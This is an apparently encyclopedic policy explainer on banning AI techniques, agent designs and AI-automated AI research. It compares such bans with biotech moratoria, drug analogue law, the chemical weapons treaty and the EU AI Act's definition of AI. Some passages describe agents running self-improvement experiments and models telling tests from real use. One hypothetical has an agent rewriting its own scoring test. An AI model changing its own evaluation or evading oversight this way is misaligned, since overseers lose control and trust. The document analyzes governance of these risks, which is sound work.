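# Prohibiting AI techniques, architectures and AI-automated AI research

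## What it means to ban a method

A method ban is a law, treaty or other binding rule that forbids a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems or doing AI research, regardless of the finished system's purpose. Most proposals to restrict AI instead target a particular model, an amount of computing power, or an application such as facial recognition. Proposals to ban methods focus on autonomous agents, systems that modify themselves without limit, and AI that does AI research.

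Much of the interest in such bans stems from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one again. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this was a futuristic abstraction until recently, and that AI companies are now starting to pursue it. A government that wanted to stop it would first have to decide exactly what to prohibit.

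### Four things a ban can name

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should stop trying to define "AI" and focus on the source of risk: how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. Regulators also use a fourth factor, the amount of computation used in training.

Training a large model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A treaty could turn a similar number into a ceiling, and *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states forbid any training run above a chosen threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, since better algorithms keep lowering the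 amount that a given capability requires, but still recommends it because regulators can measure it early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, accepts compute only as an initial filter, because a small model may be harmful and a large one benign. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training models to reason step by step has yielded a lot of capability for little computation, so total training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

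A capability ban targets the danger directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks. Such a rule applies whatever technique is used, but nobody can test a system until someone has built it or come close. Bans on a use are the most familiar kind. Schuett notes that San Francisco and Boston barred the authorities from using facial recognition for law enforcement. The same software remains legal for unlocking a phone.

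Unlike these, a method ban applies from the day a developer starts work, before a dangerous system exists and whatever the developer plans to do with the finished product. Schuett graded definitions based on technique against six requirements for legal terms, drawn from European and American law or good drafting practice. They did well on precision, clarity and ease of application, because a developer knows whether it used reinforcement learning (training by reward). But they were a poor match for the risks a lawmaker cares about, because no single technique accounts for those risks and a harmless game-playing program may also use reinforcement learning. Schuett proposed combining elements, such as a technique and an application.

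### How developers build models, agents and automated researchers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as radiological images, or rewards it for good answers. A program called the training code controls the whole process, including the model's size, the order of the data, and how much each error changes the weights. Much AI research consists of changing that code, training a small model to see whether the change helped, and then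 trying the successful changes at larger scale.

A finished model takes an input, returns an output and stops. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that feeds its outputs back in, stores notes for it and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Together they form an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classes a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. So a ban on agent designs forbids the software around the model, which a developer's customers can also write, and may leave the model itself legal.

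A self-modifying system may revise a draft answer, rewrite its own scaffold, or generate the data for its next round of training. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers on such systems, distinguishing mainly between bounded and open-ended improvement. In bounded improvement, the system works toward a fixed external measure, such as a suite of software tests. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the measure or the mechanism that produces the improvements, and nothing external anchors the process. Nearly all the papers concern bounded improvement.

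Automated AI research means AI systems doing the scientific and engineering work that makes AI more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the term broadly to any use of AI that speeds up this work, which would include a programmer's autocomplete. Such research can lead to recursive self-improvement without any system modifying itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the improvement loop can run through agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware together, provided that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next.

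### One night of experiments

Suppose a company leaves an agent running overnight with access to the code that trained the agent's own model. The agent changes a few lines, trains a small test model for a few minutes and checks its score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and then tries another. In the morning, the company adds the best changes to the training code for its next model.

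Something close to this happened in March 2026. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, left an agent for two days to tune the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The code was only 630 lines long, and the agent was working on a much less sophisticated model than the one it ran on.

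Each kind of ban would treat the company's overnight run differently:

| Ban on | Does it cover the run? | When it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | If a later, full-scale run crosses the line | Number of chips, running time |
| A capability | No | If a later model crosses the line | Test results |
| A use, such as police facial recognition | No | If someone puts a later model to that use | Records of deployment |
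| Autonomous agents | Yes | When the loop starts | The scaffold's code, activity logs |
| Open-ended self-modification | Doubtful | When the agent can change the score as well | The agent's permissions, edit history |
| Automated AI research | Yes | At the agent's first experiment | Edit history, experiment logs, staff testimony |

The run falls far below the European compute threshold. A high-end chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so eight hours on one chip come to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/350,000 of the threshold. Even on a thousand chips, the run would reach only about 1/350 of it. But the night's work weakens the threshold by reducing the computation needed for a given result. If each such night cut that computation by 11%, and the savings compounded and carried over to large models, six nights would halve it. For that reason, *The Closing Window*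 would both cap training and restrict research that makes the cap less effective.

An inspector enforcing a capability ban would also find nothing that night, because the test models are tiny and the agent's real product is a recipe. The inspector could find a violation only after the company had trained a full model from the recipe, and testing might miss it even then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now distinguish a test from real use more often.

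Whether a use ban could help depends on what counts as a use. Having an AI agent do research for the next model is a use of the existing model inside the agent, even though nobody has yet used the next one. *The Closing Window* lists AI research among the workloads that monitors might have to look for if catastrophically dangerous models came to exist. A lawmaker could therefore write a ban on AI-automated AI research either as a limit on what people may do with existing models or as a limit on how they may build new ones.

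What a method ban covers depends heavily on its wording. A ban on open-ended self-modification probably would not cover the company's overnight run, which is bounded because the score stays fixed. A ban on a system improving *itself* would not cover Karpathy's two-day experiment, because his agent worked on another model. Schuett's sample definition of recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", has this gap, and it arguably covers a chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake. A ban on automated AI research would clearly cover both the overnight run and Karpathy's experiment.

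Violations are hard to prove because most of the evidence is inside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to obtain this evidence, including whistleblowers, automated code review and sting operations. A large training run is easier to detect from outside than work on a single chip, because it fills a building and draws a great deal of power.

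### The case for early action, and three difficulties

Governments may ban the wrong thing if they act early, but if they wait for proof of danger, it may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A method ban partly avoids the dilemma because it doesn't require forecasting what the next model will be able to do. This is a major advantage if Conitzer is right that nobody has a clear framework even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that rules that start at public release don't address automated research inside companies. *The Closing Window* argues that once catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running them, and that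 never training such models would cost far less.

But a legislature that cannot say what a method leads to will struggle to show that banning it is proportionate, and Schuett's harmless game-playing programs are again an objection. The argument for banning a method without a forecast looks stronger for automated research, where the worry is about the process itself, than for agent designs, which companies already use for customer service and web searches.

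A ban on a method is hard to write because methods change fast. In the core of their collection of papers on self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues counted fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Someone drafting a ban in early 2024 would have had little to define. Schuett thought it highly uncertain whether current techniques would remain in use, and noted that a broad definition of a technique lasts longer but is less precise.

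Developers can also rename a banned method or rebuild it. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of automated search procedures that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to choose model designs and data. Karpathy answered that an older procedure of this type was far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Kahn explains that AutoML tends to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Both sides have a point, which makes a ban hard to draft. A company could try to evade a ban on agents that do AI research by calling its agent AutoML, but a ban wide enough to cover AutoML would outlaw a routine tool. The company could also have an employee approve the agent's changes each morning without reading them, and describe the work as human research with AI assistance.

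*A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with extinction risk from AI, attempts a narrower wording. Its rule against AIs improving other AIs covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimization, and exempts human-written code. A critic of the plan had called the rule either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

Separating dangerous research from safe research is probably the hardest part. Karpathy remarked that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. If the overnight agent is scored on training speed, it does capabilities research, which makes general-purpose AI more capable. The same agent and scaffold would be doing safety research, which aims to make AI more reliable, understandable or controllable, if the score were how reliably a model refuses to help with weapons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated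 AI Research* quotes one of 25 AI researchers in a recent survey, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway improvement that prompted it.

### Lists and purposes

A drafter can define the scope of a ban in two basic ways. A list-based definition names each forbidden item. A purpose-based definition covers anything made for a stated purpose or having a stated effect.

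The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both a general definition and lists of specific chemicals. The definition, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and held in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Chlorine therefore counts as a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, but not when a water plant uses it for treatment. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on the treaty, says the definition takes this form because the convention is meant to cover chemicals that nobody has developed yet. Inspectors use the lists to determine what to check, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

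A list of forbidden AI techniques would be easy to apply, but it would go out of date as soon as someone published a new technique or renamed an old one. A ban based on purpose, such as one on any research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, holds up better against these changes. But it depends on distinguishing safe research from dangerous research, and inspectors need evidence of purpose or effect to do that. In chemistry, quantity provides some of that evidence, because tonnes of a precursor are hard to explain without an industry that uses it. Quantity doesn't provide similar evidence for AI training code, which can fit in a 630-line file.

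A list can also name the methods that are allowed. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts research that contributes to frontier AI development, which is a purpose-based rule. It also has inspectors check that medium-scale training runs use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist, and treats a novel method as evidence that someone has done restricted research. With a whitelist, a developer gains nothing by renaming a method, but every new technique, even a harmless one, is off limits for those runs until somebody approves it.

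## Since 1974: How biology and drug law banned methods and substances

Scientists and legislators have been writing bans on methods and substances for half a century, and other people have been looking for gaps in the wording for almost as long. Biology and drug control provide the fullest record of how definitions hold up when people have a reason to get around them.

### Gene splicing and the 1974 moratorium

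By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The result is called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, and some of the researchers worried because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published its response in July 1974.

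In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building plasmids that might give a bacterial strain a toxin or an antibiotic resistance it did not already carry, or that combined resistances in a way not found in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. They asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans for a larger group of experiments, which spliced ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They conceded that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be lost.

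The committee's letter picked out particular kinds of experiment and did not ask anyone to give up the technique. Berg recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that this was because nobody could claim every conceivable experiment was dangerous. A biologist could usually tell whether the letter covered a planned experiment by asking what the inserted DNA did and whether the host already had it.

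Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique, that no products depended on it yet, and that the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow.

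That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. The National Academy of Sciences published its conclusions as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The participants largely replaced the moratorium with containment. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker host bacteria, which would die if they escaped. The participants still held that a few experiments should not be done yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or cloning toxin genes.

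The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set out four levels of laboratory security, three levels of biological containment and six classes of forbidden experiment. Local biosafety committees checked the work at each institution, and a national advisory committee reviewed hard cases and advised the NIH director, who made the final decision. NIH had no power over companies that took none of its money. But if an institution does take NIH money, the guidelines bind all of it, including projects NIH does not fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone there, including companies.

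The first well-known breach was a minor one in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. When the researchers realized their mistake, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

NIH relaxed the guidelines because scientists measured the risk. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then spliced the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the modified bacteria under maximum containment, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH lowered the containment requirements from 1979 onward, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with a requirement to get approval first.

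The definition had a deeper problem, which was that it covered a technique rather than a danger. The guidelines applied to a laboratory splicing a harmless gene into a harmless microbe but not to one growing natural anthrax. Once machines could synthesize long stretches of DNA without splicing, NIH had to amend the text to include synthetic molecules, effective in 2013. In August 2026 the agency proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy whose scope is defined by hazard. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research". In a comparison with the current rules, NIH (2026) lists what the new scope would add, including natural disease agents, toxins and prions, provided that the work carries a known or potential risk to human health.

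### Gain-of-function research since 2014

A dispute over a narrower set of experiments has shown that hazard is also hard to define. "Gain of function" is a laboratory term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such changes are harmless. The term became political in 2011, when laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they were trying to make the lethal H5N1 bird flu pass easily between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Supporters say these experiments show which mutations to watch for in the wild and help prepare vaccines. Opponents say an accident could start a pandemic and researchers could learn as much from safer methods.

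In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause applied to projects that "could be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it thought the pause covered. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the New York Times for *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (2017) that the pause had halted 21 projects. Over three years, NIH made exceptions to fund ten of them.

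The most disputed decision concerned an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit. Part of the study took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers gave one bat virus the spike proteins of eight others. Viruses use these proteins to attach to cells, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics said the pause should have covered this experiment. Defenders replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had enhanced nothing. The wording of the pause supported either reading. NIH, which was funding the work, reportedly sided with the defenders and did not apply the pause.

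When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, a review framework called P3CO replaced it. Agencies were to send a proposal to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services if they expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that reached the panel. Two were flu studies that had won funding in 2013, lost part of it in the 2014 pause, and got that part back in 2019 after the panel asked for changes. The panel received the other two in 2019 and 2024 and turned down the portions involving enhanced pathogens.

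Four referrals in about seven years could mean that very few scientists propose such work, or that program officers at the funding agency, who decided what to refer, read the definition narrowly. Outsiders had little way to tell, because the department did not publish the panel's assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after referral. In 2026, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the department still did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

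In May 2024, the Biden administration tried to clarify the definitions with a two-tier policy. One tier covered work with listed agents and toxins that could be misused, and a stricter one covered experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

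The order defined this research by its outcomes, regardless of the organism. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, gave grantees until June 30 to review their own projects. After its own internal review, NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter from its deputy director flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organization, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. The debate had not begun over tuberculosis, but the review may have hit the field so hard because the order's list of outcomes includes resistance to a useful drug, and a standard way to learn how a drug kills a bacterium is to breed mutants that survive it.

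The White House missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally arrived on July 20, 2026, and its text announces a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for work on a biological agent that aims at any of seven outcomes, brings one about, or carries a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the work could also have serious consequences for society:

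1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Taken alone, the outcomes cover much ordinary biology. For example, adapting a human virus to mice to test a vaccine changes which hosts it infects. The condition about consequences for society has to exempt such work, so whether a project is covered depends mostly on a forecast. A second category, "potential" gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. It can still be funded if an independent review body finds that it does not meet the full definition. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect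 it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it never defines a "substantial risk". A project's funding therefore depends on whether a committee judges its risk to be substantial or only non-trivial. In a news report summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

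The process for deciding doubtful cases is much stronger than in 2017. The lead scientist attests in writing whether a proposal falls under either definition. If that is in doubt, a local committee of at least five people analyzes the risks and benefits, and a single national body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that work is not covered. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls under either definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation.

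The policy still does not cover privately funded work, and its drafters acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a law to cover it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector, and warns that a funding ban may push scientists there or abroad.

The new policy changed little in practice for several months after its release. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until the agency has issued its own guidance and the review body exists. The deadlines for these two steps fell in October and November 2026. ASPR has said that a federally funded research center will run the body, with details to come.

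### Chemists against the drug schedules

Drug law is a harsher test of a ban's definitions than biology is, because drug makers have a direct financial reason to get around them, while biologists who stretch a definition mostly want to get on with their research.

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 bans drugs by naming each one on lists called schedules. Around 1979, underground chemists in California began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, the opioid fentanyl with one small group of atoms added. It was at least as dangerous as heroin, but it was legal because it was not on any schedule. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added it in 1981, and chemists switched to other variants. Congress gave the agency emergency listing powers in 1984, but officials still had to find and name each molecule after dealers had begun selling it.

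In 1986 Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act to try to cover new drugs before chemists created them. An analogue is a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in either of the two strictest schedules. Most courts also require either that its effect be substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. The law treats an analogue meant for human consumption like a drug in the strictest schedule.

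Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity between molecules. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado heard experts disagree about whether a compound called AET resembled two scheduled hallucinogens, and dismissed the charges because the law was too vague as applied to AET. Most later vagueness challenges failed, but juries still decide similarity one substance at a time, and one jury's decision doesn't bind the next. Sellers also tried to get around the requirement that an analogue be intended for human consumption. They sold stimulants as "bath salts" and synthetic cannabinoids as incense, in packets marked "not for human consumption". Prosecutors could often show that the label was a sham, but they had to do so in every case. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a bath-salts case, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the seller knew the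 substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

For fentanyl, lawmakers defined a whole family of substances by chemical structure instead of relying on similarity to a banned drug. The DEA did this in a temporary order in 2018, and Congress made it permanent with the HALT Fentanyl Act in July 2025. The law lists five places where a chemist might alter the fentanyl molecule and the kinds of change that count at each. Any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of those changes is illegal, even if nobody has ever made it. A chemist can check a molecule against this definition on paper, without arguing about resemblance or testing the drug on anyone. However, the class includes molecules whose effects are unknown, and critics objected that some might be inert and others might even be useful as overdose antidotes.

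The rule also covers only substances structurally related to fentanyl. Nitazenes, opioids that a Swiss company developed in the 1950s but never brought to market, have a different chemical skeleton, and some are stronger than fentanyl. They began to spread in the illegal supply around 2019, the year after the DEA's class-wide order. Several things drove that spread, including a similar class-wide ban in China, but banning one structure gave suppliers a reason to look for another.

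Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which forbids the production, supply and import of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The ban applies regardless of a substance's chemistry, so a dealer gains nothing by switching to a new molecule. A definition this broad only works with exemptions, and Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, among others.

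The arguments moved to what "psychoactive" meant and which substances were exempt. The government's scientific advisers concluded in 2016 that the law didn't cover poppers, because these inhalants dilate blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that indirect effects count. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 after the defense argued that laughing gas is a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument within weeks, and in 2023 the government listed the gas by name under the older drug law. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the new drugs and that street dealers had taken over much of the trade.

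### The Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, and its definition has covered new chemicals better than any of these drug laws have. Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents during the 1970s and 1980s, and the treaty's lists did not include them. When someone used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, governments could call it a chemical weapon without first amending any law or treaty, because the poisoner's purpose was enough to make it one.

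In November 2019, member states added two groups of Novichok agents to the strictest list, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997. States must declare any chemicals on that list that they hold and open the sites to inspectors. The OPCW found that the substance that poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020 was structurally similar to the newly listed agents but was not itself listed. The treaty's general definition of chemical weapons still covered it.

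A purpose-based definition makes a hidden program illegal, but someone still has to discover it. In September 2017, six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire *declared* stockpile.

### What transfers to AI

NIH had leverage because laboratories wanted its grants. The companies at the frontier of AI pay for their own research, so a funding ban like those of 2014 and 2026 would barely affect them, and a government would need a statute from the start. The 2026 policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including designing new organisms on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The ban applies when researchers propose to make the organism. Unlike nuclear secrecy law, the policy leaves most work on paper and in software unrestricted and relies on a physical step that officials can watch for. AI research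 has no equivalent step, because the code that researchers design is also what runs.

Drug law is precise because it rests on physical evidence. A forensic chemist can identify a seized powder, a second laboratory can repeat the analysis, and the fentanyl class works because a molecule has one structure that anyone can draw. Training methods have no such structure. Two programs that share almost no code may do the same thing, and a small edit may completely change what a program does. Under a "substantially similar" test for AI methods, juries would, like the Colorado court, hear from experts who have no common standard for judging similarity. A similar dispute has already arisen over whether Karpathy's agent was merely AutoML.

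Engineers can measure whether a change to the training code saves computation, so an effect-based rule on the British model seems more workable, but its exemptions would be hard to write. Parliament could write a short list because people already knew which psychoactive substances they wanted to keep legal. Nobody has such a list for AI research, where faster training helps almost every project, including work on safety. The suspended tuberculosis grants show the risk of officials applying a broad list of outcomes in a hurry.

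The 1974 moratorium may still be a useful model for AI. Only a few companies can train the largest models, much as only a few laboratories could splice DNA, and a short list of prohibited experiments could be just as clear to researchers. The list might include letting an agent rewrite both its own training code and the test that scores it. But AI companies could lose revenue during a pause, while Berg's colleagues lost only some months of work. There also might not be enough evidence to lift an AI moratorium with confidence. Biologists could learn something about the danger to people by feeding spliced bacteria to mice, but a trial of self-improvement in a small, contained model might show nothing alarming and still reveal little about a large one.

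The 2026 attestation system would be easier to copy. AI companies keep detailed logs of their experiments, and an outside auditor could check a random sample of those that staff had marked as not covered. Such audits would address a weakness seen in both the Wuhan dispute and the P3CO years, when the organization with a stake in the research also decided whether the rule applied. An AI version of the system would need a penalty other than the loss of a grant.

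## 2021 to 2025: The European Union lists AI techniques in a law, then drops the list

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, its draft defined an AI system by a list of techniques used to build it. The final law, in force since August 1, 2024, has no such list in its definition. The list would only have determined which software the law applied to, and would not have banned any technique. But its drafters had to solve much the same problem as anyone writing a ban on AI techniques.

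### The list in Annex I

Under the 2021 proposal, software counted as an AI system if it met two conditions. The developer had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I, and the software had to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of objectives that people had set. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post from less than two weeks after the proposal, reproduces the list, which had three groups:

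1. machine learning, in which a program learns from data or rewards, including deep learning with many-layered neural networks
2. logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human specialists have supplied
3. statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising probabilities as data come in), and search and optimization methods

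Article 4 allowed the Commission to amend the list by delegated act. The Commission could make a change on its own, and the change would stand unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objected. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains that this power was meant to keep the definition technology-neutral and future-proof.

The Commission had to base its updates on "characteristics that are similar" to those of the techniques already listed. This resembles the "substantially similar" test in American drug law, but it would probably have been easier to comply with, because the Commission would have decided what was similar publicly and in advance instead of leaving the question to a jury in each case.

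### Too broad, too slow and aimed at the wrong thing

The blogger wrote approvingly that the list "includes everything". Some governments were unhappy with its breadth. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of national comments, Ireland warned that the definition could cover "ordinary automated processes" that involve no AI. The definition was this broad mainly because the list's third group included methods such as fitting a line to data, which mathematicians have done since 1805 and any spreadsheet can do.

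Legal scholars also worried that the list would cover too little. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) cites one work for the concern that the list would miss future techniques and another for the doubt that anyone could update it fast enough. This objection looks weaker in hindsight. Language models became a mass product only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the 2021 list would have covered them without amendment because they are neural networks. The list would have stayed current because its headings were so general, which is also why it covered spreadsheets.

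The procedure for updating the list was also controversial. Jean-Paul Garraud, a French member of the European Parliament, proposed allowing changes only through the ordinary legislative procedure, according to Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. That would have given elected legislators control over the law's scope, but the AI Act itself took more than three years to get through that procedure. Any amendable list involves this trade-off between speed and democratic control, including the categories of restricted research in the 2025 treaty on superintelligence.

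Finland raised the more basic problem that the same technique can have both harmful and harmless uses. It noted in a companion volume of *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* that image recognition can pick out members of an ethnic minority, and that the same components can help a vehicle tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Schuett's harmless game-playing program had illustrated the same problem.

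### From a list to "inference"

The Council of the EU first tried to keep the list and narrow the definition around it. Its compromise text of November 29, 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, added a requirement that an AI system work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". This was meant to exclude traditional software. The text would also have required the Commission to review the list every 24 months.

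The Council went further in the position it adopted on December 6, 2022, which limited the definition of AI systems to those developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Council dropped the statistical group and the annex, but its position would still have let the Commission specify the two remaining approaches in more detail.

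Dropping the third group gave developers a reason to call their products statistics instead of machine learning, because that label could now take a product out of the law altogether. Logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as a loan default, could reasonably be given either label. The Council classified it as a machine learning technique in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, but the final Act leaves that statement out.

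The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of amendments adopted on June 14, 2023, had no list of techniques. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs that influence its surroundings. This wording followed a definition that other governments were also using, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

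The final Article 3(1) combines these ideas. Under it, an AI system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy by design, and may adapt after deployment. The system has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments.

Most of these elements exclude very little software. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no human has exactly specified, even when a person types in every input. Adaptiveness, the ability to learn while in use, is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" have it. Inference is therefore the main element that separates AI from other software. Recital 12 describes it partly as the capability to derive models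 or algorithms from data, and says the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people.

### The case for technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law defines a product by what it does, however it is built. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that legislators chose this kind of definition to avoid having to keep rewriting it as AI designs changed. Such a definition also treats products that do the same job alike, and developers cannot escape it by switching techniques.

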